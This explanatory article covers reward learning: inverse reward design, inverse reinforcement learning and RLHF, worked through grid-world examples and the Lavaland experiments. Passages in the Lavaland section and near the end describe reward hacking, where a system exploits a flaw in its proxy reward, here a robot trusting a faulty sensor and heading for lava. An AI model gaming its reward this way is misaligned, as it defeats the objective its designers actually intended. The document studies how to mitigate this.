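# Learning human preferences as AI objectives: inverse reward design and preference-based methods

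## What does it mean to learn an AI system's objective from people?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which an AI system works out its objective from evidence about what people want. The evidence can be a person's behaviour, their choices between outputs, or even a formula an engineer has written, provided the system treats the formula as a clue to the objective and not as a complete definition of it. Researchers developed the idea on robots and simulated agents, and one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became central to training large language models.

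The older practice is to write the objective by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) opens with an engineer, Alice, who does this for a robot that has to reach a target. Alice expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise them and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. When the robot encounters lava, which the perception system was not trained on, the system returns a meaningless classification. This produces an arbitrary score, so the robot may well drive into the lava.

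The optimisation worked correctly in this story. Alice's true objective, meaning what she actually wanted, would have penalised lava heavily. But she wrote a proxy reward, a stand-in that agreed with the true objective on all the terrain she had thought about. More care might have prevented her mistake, but some rewards are hard to write even with care. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The robot's reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to construct a suitable one.

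### A grid world small enough to compute

Alice's problem fits on eight squares:

| start | grass | grass | target |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirt | dirt | dirt | dirt |

The state is the square the robot stands on. The robot's actions are up, down, left and right. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start until the robot reaches the target or runs out of time. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and a reward function assigns a number to each state (in some versions, to each state and action together).

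These, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next and a limit on the number of steps, make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Many versions also include a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

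Alice doesn't want to score every square separately, so she uses features: how many dirt, grass and lava squares the robot enters, and whether it reaches the target. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In symbols, r(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ), where ξ is the trajectory, φ(ξ) its list of features and w the list of weights. Suppose Alice picks weights of −1 for dirt, −2.5 for grass and +10 for the target. The direct route crosses two grass squares and scores 10 − 5 = 5. The detour along the bottom row enters four dirt squares and scores 10 − 4 = 6, so the robot takes the detour, as Alice hoped.

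If the two grass squares are replaced with lava, the robot has a problem Alice didn't plan for. She gave lava no weight, which in a linear reward is the same as a weight of zero. The direct route scores 10 and the detour still scores 6, so the robot goes through the lava. If Alice's true weight on lava is −20, the trip was worth −30 to her.

Linearity is also a real restriction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the features had been the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no set of weights would have come close to the true objective.

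### What a reward number assumes about preferences

People have, at best, an ordering of options by which are at least as good as others, not a reward function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains when numbers can represent such an ordering. Suppose the ordering is complete (the person can rank any two options, or call them equal) and transitive (if C is at least as good as B, and B as A, then C is at least as good as A). Then, for a finite set of options, there is a utility function that gives better options higher numbers.

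Those numbers only show the order of the options, so averaging them makes no sense. An even gamble between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Relabeling the best option from 5 to 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which makes it look better than the first. A robot that can't be sure what its actions will lead to needs averages, so it needs numbers whose differences are meaningful.

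Lotteries let us measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. In the encyclopedia's example, a person prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday. We offer them a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until they are indifferent. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75.

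John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s when this procedure works in general. Besides completeness and transitivity, their theorem requires two conditions:

- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same third option into two lotteries, with the same probability, never changes which of them is better.

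A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the person does. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales, so two people's utilities have no common scale without further assumptions.

The well-known defence of transitivity is that someone with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up back where they started, with less money. Completeness is harder to defend, because it isn't obvious that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Completeness holds automatically if a preference is whatever a person picks, since they have to pick something, but if a preference is a judgement about which option is better, the person may not have one. This matters in practice.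 Christiano and colleagues let their raters mark two video clips as impossible to compare, and then left those answers out of the training data.

Independence fails in a case from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so no utility function over the dollar prizes fits both choices. Whether that makes these people irrational is still disputed.

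Reinforcement learning then adds a further assumption. Utility attaches to whole outcomes, which for a robot means whole trajectories, while a reward function scores single steps and adds them up. The computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured that this is enough to express anything we mean by a goal, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what it takes. The four conditions alone do allow a reward for each step, namely the change in utility that the step brings, but that reward can depend on the entire history before it. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth condition:

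u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here u is utility, t is a single step, A and B are two possible continuations, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. Under this condition, putting the same step before both continuations can only scale the difference between their utilities by γ(t). When γ(t) is always 1, total reward is a plain sum. Bowling and colleagues proved that the five conditions together are necessary and sufficient, and extended the result to Alice's situation, where one party holds the preferences and another does the maximising.

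Ordinary preferences can easily break this condition. Suppose a lawn recovers from one step but not from two, so Alice finds one step on grass exactly as good as one step on dirt. If the robot has already stepped on the grass, she is no longer indifferent, because a second step on grass would kill the lawn. The difference in value was zero before, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero, so the condition fails. Alice can repair this by adding to the state a record of whether the robot has already stepped on the grass. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on both her preferences and how much of the past she includes in the state.

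*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) separates two assumptions that are easily confused. The first is that a person's ranking of possible futures never depends on the past. Under this assumption, each step needs two numbers, a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows. Dropping the multiplier requires a stronger assumption, which the paper calls additivity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that any single-number reward can only encode goals that allow every pair of outcomes to be compared on a common scale.

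### Imperfect choosers and updated beliefs

Even if Alice's preferences meet every condition, the machine sees only her choices, and people slip. The most common model of slipping is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward):

P(option i) = exp(β rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β rⱼ)

The sum runs over the choice set, the options the person is assumed to have chosen from. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. If there are two options and their rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better one with probability 50% at β = 0, e / (e + 1) or about 73% at β = 1, and about 95% at β = 3.

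Only differences in reward matter in this formula, since adding 5 to every option's reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Choices alone also can't separate β from the scale of the rewards, so a careful person with mild preferences can have the same choice probabilities as a careless person with strong ones. A person who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of their preferences, but under this model the frequency of mistakes also measures how far apart two options are, because the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other equals β times the reward gap. Mistakes therefore serve the same purpose as the holiday lotteries, provided that people err in the way the formula assumes.

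Christiano and colleagues used the same formula to model comparisons of short video clips, summing the rewards over each clip. They trace it to the Luce–Shepard choice rule from psychology, whose two-option form is the Bradley–Terry model, long familiar in statistics. They left out discounting, and they note that this assumes the rater doesn't care when things happen within a clip.

A model of choice can run backwards, from choices to rewards, by Bayes' rule:

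P(w | choice) ∝ P(choice | w) × P(w)

P(w) is the probability the machine assigns to the weights w before it observes the choice. The rule multiplies that probability by how likely the choice would be if w were the true objective, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

On the original grid, suppose the machine doesn't know how much Alice minds grass. Her weight on grass is either −2.5 or −1.5, and the machine starts out considering the two equally likely. The detour scores 6 either way, while the direct route scores 5 if the weight is −2.5 and 7 if it is −1.5. Alice steers the robot herself and takes the detour. With β = 1 and only these two routes to choose from, the probability of that choice is 73% if the weight is −2.5 and 27% if it is −1.5, so the machine's belief in −2.5 rises from 50% to 73%. Three detours in a row would bring it to 95%, while two detours and one trip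 across the grass would leave it at 73%.

The machine can't learn the weight on lava this way. Suppose one hypothesis sets that weight at 0 and another at −20. The original grid has no lava, so both hypotheses give every route the same score and every choice the same probability. Even after a thousand trips, the machine's belief in each is unchanged. This is called partial identifiability, which means that several objectives fit the evidence equally well, however much of it there is. A machine that keeps the whole distribution remains uncertain about lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used that uncertainty to steer a simulated robot away from lava its designer had forgotten. Many methods don't keep the distribution. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, trained several networks on the comparisons and averaged them into one estimate.

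### Two families of evidence

Inverse methods start from something a person did. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) the evidence is behaviour, such as Alice's trips around the grid. In inverse reward design (IRD) it is the proxy reward she wrote and the setting she wrote it for. Preference-based learning instead starts by asking a person which of two or more outputs is better.

Inverse methods are older than preference-based ones. Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the inverse problem for control systems in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it to MDPs in 2000. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterises all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and derives three algorithms for extracting one. Usually a great many reward functions qualify, and much of the work since 2000 has gone into extra criteria for choosing among them.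 *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) still describes the problem as ill-posed because so many reward functions fit.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) took a different approach in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguishing between the reward an agent learns from and the "fitness" by which an outsider judges it. Their simulated agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained fitness only for time spent not hungry, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. The best of the 3,240 reward functions they tried beat every reward based on fitness alone. It penalised being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) more than being hungry alone (−0.01), although thirst didn't count in the fitness score. So the best reward to give a limited learner can differ from the true objective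 even when nobody has made a mistake. Singh, Lewis and colleagues later extended the framework to non-Markov environments in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the reward design problem from a 2010 version of that work and made the designer the fallible one instead of the machine. Alice, the designer, picks a proxy reward that does roughly well in the setting she has in mind, and the machine infers from her choice what she probably wanted.

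*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) dates preference-based reinforcement learning to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently. The method is appealing partly because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could never demonstrate, such as that of a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human's. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that it could work at scale. Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per comparison. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of comparisons was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robotics tasks they tried, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task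 with no obvious reward function.

The method was later named RLHF, and Kaufmann and colleagues credit it with a decisive role in directing language models towards human objectives. For a language model, the trajectory is a prompt and its response. Typically, raters compare responses, developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to score well on the reward model. Developers have since relaxed each part of this procedure. Some take the comparisons from another AI system, and some skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Li (2026) observes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that most AI systems deployed at scale still rest on the assumption that a machine that matches people's preferences will also match their values, which Li and a growing number of philosophers doubt.

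## How can an objective be inferred from behaviour or from a written reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning has to rule out a trivial answer before it can find a useful one. A reward of zero on every square makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything a person might do. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell proved that a policy is optimal if and only if the rewards satisfy an inequality for every alternative action a:

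(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, P holds the transition probabilities under the person's policy, Pₐ holds those under action a, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the expected total discounted reward from that state onward. So the inequality requires that departing from the policy for one step never leads, on average, to states of higher value.

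The inequality is linear in R, so a linear programme can search all the rewards that satisfy it. Ng and Russell looked for the reward that puts the widest gap between the person's action and the next best one. This excludes a reward function that is zero everywhere, because its gap is zero. They also had to cap the size of the rewards, because otherwise multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gap tenfold.

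### Maximum-margin, Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a maximum-margin method for the more common case in which the machine sees only examples of the person's behaviour. They assumed a linear reward, so a policy's expected reward depends only on its average feature totals. The method is a loop:

1. Start with any policy.
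2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the person outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Solve the MDP for those weights and add the resulting policy to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin falls below a small number ε.

When the loop stops, some random mixture of the collected policies has feature totals within ε of the person's. If the true weights have length at most 1, the mixture's true reward falls short of the person's by at most ε, whatever those weights are. The robot can do nearly as well as the person without recovering the reward. According to course slides from the University of Toronto, the number of demonstrations required grows with the number of features, not with the number of states or the complexity of the person's policy. But the guarantee holds only in the world where the person gave the demonstrations.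 On a new map the robot needs the true weights, and the loop's last guess at them may be far off.

A margin is not a probability, and Ng and Russell's condition gives only an all-or-nothing likelihood, because a reward either makes the behaviour optimal or doesn't. Such a rule handles mistakes poorly. Suppose Alice steers her robot around the original eight-square grid three times, taking the dirt detour twice and crossing the grass once. The detour scores 6 and the direct route scores 10 plus twice the weight on grass. Only a weight of −2 makes both routes optimal, and at that weight she would be indifferent between them.

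Bayesian IRL allows for slips. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the likelihood that most Bayesian methods take from Ramachandran and Amir:

P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q(s, a; w)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; w))

Q(s, a; w) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, if w is the true list of weights. The model applies Boltzmann-rational choice to single actions. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed actions by the prior P(w) gives the posterior over w, up to a constant factor.

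On the eight-square grid, Alice's first move, down or right, determines which of the two routes she takes, so the machine's belief about her weight on grass changes just as it did when she chose between whole routes. As β grows without limit, the probability of any suboptimal action goes to zero, and the model reduces to the all-or-nothing rule.

The drawback is the amount of computation, since finding the Q-values for each candidate w requires solving the MDP again. Ramachandran and Amir used Markov-chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the candidates that visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Successive candidates differ only slightly, so each solution can start from the previous one.

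Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assigns probabilities to whole trajectories instead:

P(ξ | w) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ(ξ′)) over every possible trajectory ξ′. The scale of the weights includes the rationality parameter. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the average feature totals in the demonstrations, and the formula gives the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result as the most non-committal reward consistent with the demonstrations.

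Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) write out the log-likelihood, which for N demonstrations is

L(w) = Σₙ w · φ(ξₙ) − N log Z(w)

Its slope in each weight is the observed total of that feature minus the total the model predicts. Fitting therefore raises a weight when the observed total is higher than predicted and lowers it when the total is lower. Alice entered two grass squares in three trips, an average of 0.67. If the model includes only her two routes, it predicts that average when the weight on grass is −2.35. If she had taken the detour every time, no finite weight would fit best, because the likelihood would keep rising as the weight fell. A prior or a penalty on large weights fixes this.

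Random outcomes cause a subtler problem. A person chooses actions, but chance partly determines the trajectory, so the model shouldn't attribute all of it to the person's choices. Snoswell and colleagues call the original derivation for such environments heuristic. They replaced it with one that minimises a KL-divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and this also gave them an algorithm that needs no model of the environment's dynamics.

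### IRL and language models

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process (MDP). The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition appends the token to the text. A developer knows every part of this MDP except the reward.

Developers commonly begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce expert responses token by token. This imitates the experts without inferring a reward that would explain their responses. Imitation has a known weakness, for which Sun and van der Schaar cite a 2011 theorem. The learner trains on situations the expert reached, but when it acts alone, one mistake takes it into an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more. The theorem's bound on expected mistakes grows with the square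 of the number of steps.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that fine-tuning is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Under standard assumptions and without discounting, the fine-tuning objective is equivalent to that of an existing IRL algorithm, so the tuned model implicitly contains a reward for every token. The paper gives a way to extract this reward and use it for further reinforcement learning.

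*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose reward functions as program code, then improves them against expert trajectories through an evolutionary search. The resulting rewards trained strong policies in tests on simulated robots, grid worlds and Android phone tasks. An engineer can also read and check the code, which is not possible with a reward stored in a neural network. The code can still omit something important, as Alice's reward function omitted lava.

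### The inverse reward design problem

Writing a reward function is also something a person does, so a machine can treat it as evidence in the way that IRL treats a demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the designer's task, the reward design problem, which they define as a tuple ⟨r\*, M̃, R̃, π(· | r̃, M̃)⟩:

- r\* is the true objective.
- M̃ is the training world, an MDP without its reward function.
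- R̃ is the set of proxy rewards the designer could write.
- π(· | r̃, M̃) is the agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory when a robot receives proxy r̃ in that world.

The designer tries to choose a written reward r̃ that makes the robot perform well under her true objective r\*. The inverse problem is the tuple ⟨R, M̃, R̃, π(· | r̃, M̃), r̃⟩, where R is the set of objectives she might have. The machine is given r̃ but not r\*, and must assign a probability to each objective in R.

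The two problems are linked by the assumption that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in the training world, judged by the true objective. The proxy's values don't have to be right anywhere else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". Inverse reward design likewise interprets a proxy by considering what else the designer could have written.

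To turn the assumption into a likelihood, we first need the behaviour each proxy would produce. The paper models the robot with the maximum-entropy formula, P(ξ | w̃) ∝ exp(w̃ · φ(ξ)), where w̃ are the proxy's weights. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of that behaviour. The behaviour is then worth w\* · φ̃ to the designer, where w\* are her true weights, and Boltzmann-rational choice among proxies gives

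P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) = exp(β w\* · φ̃) / Z̃(w\*)

The parameter β now measures how good she is at designing rewards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w), with Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w · φ̃(w′)) dw′

The integral runs over every proxy w′ she could have written, and φ̃(w′) gives the feature totals that w′ would have produced. A conference reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper found it strange to integrate over proxies, since the constant in Bayes' rule is normally an integral over hypotheses about the true objective. An algorithm can ignore that constant because it is the same for every hypothesis, but it has to keep Z̃(w), which differs from one hypothesis to the next.

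Z̃ makes the inference depend on which proxies Alice could have written. Suppose her true weight on grass is −2.5 or −1.5 with equal probability, β = 1, and the robot takes the best route under whatever proxy she writes. If she could have written only two proxies, one leading to the detour and one leading across the grass, then writing the detour proxy raises the probability of −2.5 to 73%, just as steering the detour herself did. If she could have written ten proxies, nine of which led to the detour, the probability rises only to 56%, because she would probably have picked a detour proxy whichever weight was true.

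With continuous weights there are infinitely many proxies, and finding the feature totals for even one requires solving a planning problem. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable, and the paper offers two methods for handling it.

**Sampling.** Draw N proxies at random, plan once with each, and store the resulting feature totals φᵢ. Then use

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w · φᵢ)

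φ_w stands for the totals the robot would collect by optimising the candidate w itself. Including this term improved the results. In the dissertation, Hadfield-Menell suggests that it helps because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no achievable totals score higher under w than φ_w. The dissertation also restores an exponential missing from the φ_w term in the original paper.

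**Imaginary demonstrations.** Replace the integral over proxies with one over trajectories:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × [ exp(w · φ̃) / ∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ ]^β

The expression in brackets is the maximum-entropy likelihood of one demonstration with totals φ̃. So the robot plans in the training world with the proxy, records the plan's feature totals, and runs IRL as if it had seen β demonstrations with those totals. The better the designer is assumed to be, the larger β is. This shortcut ignores how many proxies lead to the same behaviour. In the ten-proxy case it gives 73% instead of 56%.

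### Planning with an unknown weight on lava

Suppose that each step has a reward of −1, and that the robot can reach its target in four steps by crossing one lava square or in six steps by going around. Lava's true weight is 0 or −10, and p is the prior probability of −10. The training world had no lava, so the lava total would have been zero under any proxy Alice could have written. The lava weight therefore drops out of both exp(β w · φ̃) and Z̃(w), and observing her proxy does not change p.

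| Route | Score if lava is 0 | Score if lava is −10 | Expected score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −4 | −14 | −4 − 10p | −14 |
| Detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally treats the missing weight as 0 and crosses. One that maximises expected reward crosses when −4 − 10p > −6, or p < 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward over a distribution of weights is the same as planning with the average weights. The robot would behave the same way if it were certain that lava was worth −10p, so uncertainty alone doesn't change its behaviour.

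"Inverse Reward Design" instead uses a risk-averse planner, which picks the trajectory with the best worst case. With this planner, the robot never crosses as long as −10 is among the weights it considers, however small p is. In practice, it considers only a finite sample from the posterior. If p is 5% and the sample has 20 members, there is a 36% chance that none has the −10, and then the robot crosses.

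The worst case also depends on where we set zero under each hypothesis. Suppose we subtract the lava route's score from every route's score under each hypothesis. Crossing then scores 0 under both hypotheses, while the detour scores −2 if lava is harmless and +8 if it isn't. The worst case is now 0 for crossing and −2 for the detour, so the cautious planner crosses the lava, even though neither the routes nor Alice's wishes have changed. The subtraction wouldn't affect the choice of an expected-reward planner, because it changes the expected score of both routes by the same amount.

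A worst-case planner therefore needs a baseline cᵢ for each sampled list of weights wᵢ. It chooses the trajectory ξ that maximises the smallest value of wᵢ · φ(ξ) − cᵢ. The researchers tried three baselines. One fixes the value of the starting state at zero, so that a very uncertain robot tends to stay put. Another uses the feature totals from the training world, which makes the robot favour familiar behaviour. The last compares each trajectory with all the others available. The training-world baseline worked best, which the researchers attribute to the similarity between their test and training maps. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

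They also compared taking the worst case once for the whole trajectory with taking it separately at every step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, since it can apply different weights to different squares, but it was substantially more robust. It can rely on a different sample to heavily penalise each terrain, including lava, whereas the whole-trajectory version needs a single sample that heavily penalises all of them.

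### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In two of the four tests, the robot had a feature for each terrain type. One was Alice's problem, in which the proxy gives no useful information about lava. The other modelled reward hacking, in which a robot scores well on a proxy by exploiting a flaw in it. In this test, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but at test time one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A literal robot whose proxy relied on the second sensor might head straight for the lava. IRD allows for a reward that relies on the first sensor, which would have worked equally well in training, so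 a risk-averse robot goes to a target that both sensors read as a target.

The other two tests replaced the terrain features with 50 numbers per square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the square's terrain. The intended proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one test, a linear regression on 1,000 examples predicted these rewards directly from the raw numbers. In the other, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy assigned the reward for that label.

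IRD reduced contact with lava in both tests with known features. The pattern was essentially the same with raw observations, even though nothing in the robot's input was labelled as lava. Classifier features were much harder for every method, because a classifier with no label for lava has a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target, and the robot then relies on that wrong label. The paper shows these results as bar charts without printed values. The vertical scale goes up to 40% for known features and 80% for the other two tests, so contact with lava remained a real possibility with classifier features.

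These are demonstrations on toy problems, as one reviewer remarked while asking for a realistic task with a reward from a human. No person designed a reward for the tests with known features, where the proxies were random draws. The researchers list further limits themselves:

- A risk-averse robot avoids everything unfamiliar, so it would also walk past a giant pot of gold. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key remedy, an idea that later work on active IRD took up.
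- Inference requires solving many planning problems, which is a bottleneck in any complex environment.
- The rewards are linear, which limits the objectives IRD can find.
- The model treats a designer's errors as independent, whereas a real designer may make the same mistake systematically.

The independence assumption seems especially doubtful when the same designer writes several rewards, because someone who forgets about ice in one environment will probably forget about it in the next.

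### Writing a separate reward for each environment

Designers usually tune one reward across many training environments, and a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and used IRD to combine them:

P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × Πᵢ P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ)

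Each factor is the IRD likelihood for one proxy in its own environment. Multiplying them assumes that the proxies are independent given the true objective.

One environment can then supply information about the reward that another lacks. In the lava example, suppose the prior probability that lava is worth −10 is 10%, and Alice adds a training world with the same two routes. With β = 1, she chooses between a proxy that sends the robot across the lava and one that sends it around. If she writes the one that sends it around, the probability of −10 rises to 48%. That is well above the 20% threshold, so even an expected-reward planner, which Ratner and colleagues used, now takes the detour.

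Their main studies used online volunteers. Thirty worked on a grid world with five terrain types, and 60 worked on a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants saw the trajectory they were supposed to produce and adjusted the reward weights with sliders, once for each environment separately and once for all of them together. The researchers then measured regret in environments the participants hadn't seen. Regret is how much true reward the robot loses by following the inferred objective instead of the true one.

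Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, led to 69.8% less regret, and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use. Some of that gain could have come from the inference rather than from dividing the task, so the researchers also applied IRD to the single joint reward. This reduced its regret on the grid. That result is better evidence for IRD than Lavaland provides, because people had written these rewards. Separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

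Three follow-up studies on the grid, with 80 people each, tested when dividing the task helps. The average gains were smaller, with 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two, the trade-offs were trivial under either method, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as a joint one. The method lowered regret with three, five, seven or nine environments, but the reduction in time was significant only with five.

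Designing a reward was quicker in environments where many different rewards produce the right trajectory, but the robot learned less from these environments, and regret was higher after training on them. A designer who picks such environments to save effort therefore gets weaker evidence.

The participants' task was also easier than a real designer's in one respect, because they could see the behaviour they were aiming for. Ratner and colleagues showed them this behaviour so that everyone would have the same goal. The studies therefore tested whether people can translate a known trajectory into weights, not whether they can work out what the robot should do.

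More recent work also treats a written reward as only partly trustworthy but uses it differently. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy to be robust to every proxy that correlates strongly enough with the true objective, without making inferences about the designer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a policy on the written reward, asks people to compare that policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, and corrects the reward only where it was wrongly high. On benchmarks built to expose reward hacking, this substantially outperformed learning a reward from comparisons alone, which suggests that even a flawed written reward contains useful information.

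## How do comparisons between outputs become an objective?

Comparisons can repair a written reward, and they can also supply the whole objective when nobody has written one. For a language model the usual sequence, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set it out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task, then sample two or more responses to each prompt.
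2. Ask raters which response they prefer.
3. Train a reward model to give each response a score that predicts the raters' choices.
4. Train the language model, which is now the policy, to write responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### Fitting scores to choices

The third step assumes that raters are Boltzmann-rational. Developers fix β at 1, so the size of a score gap also reflects how reliable the raters are. With two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, this gives the Bradley–Terry model:

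P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose that, for the same prompt, raters pick response A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% win rate, so A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C. A therefore scores 2 more than C, and the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, although nobody has compared them. This is why the model needs so little data. Ten responses make 45 pairs, but nine gaps are enough to determine all the scores.

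Suppose raters do compare A with C, and A wins only 60% of the time. The order is still A, B, C, so the raters haven't contradicted themselves. But a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.4, not 2. With ten comparisons of each pair, chance could easily explain the difference. With a hundred of each, the difference is about four standard errors, and we can fairly conclude that the choices didn't come from one score per response and this formula. The raters may have judged different pairs by different qualities, or they may disagree with one another, but we can't tell which from the win rates alone.

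The fitting procedure does not stop when this happens. Given equal numbers of all three comparisons, the model fits a gap of about 0.46 between the scores of neighbouring outputs. It then predicts a 61% preference in each neighbouring pair, where the raters' figure was 73%, and 72% in the remaining pair, where it was 60%.

To fit the scores, developers minimise the log loss:

L(r) = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

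The average is taken over all comparisons, where y_w is the response the rater preferred and y_l is the other one. A comparison adds 0.69 to the total if the two responses have equal scores, 0.31 if the preferred one scores 1 higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Minimising the total finds the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

A list of three numbers could score A, B and C, but the policy will write responses that no rater has seen, so developers train a neural network to produce the scores. They often take the fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number.

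Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. If the best answer to one prompt scores 3 and the best answer to another scores 1, the difference is not evidence that the first answer is better.

The formula also implies that the error rate falls toward zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues expected raters to make occasional mistakes even on obvious pairs, so they assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. Half of random answers are wrong, so such a rater gets one obvious pair in twenty wrong. Fitting the plain formula to that error rate would give a gap of about 2.9, however large the true gap was.

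### Training the policy on the scores

The fourth step looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

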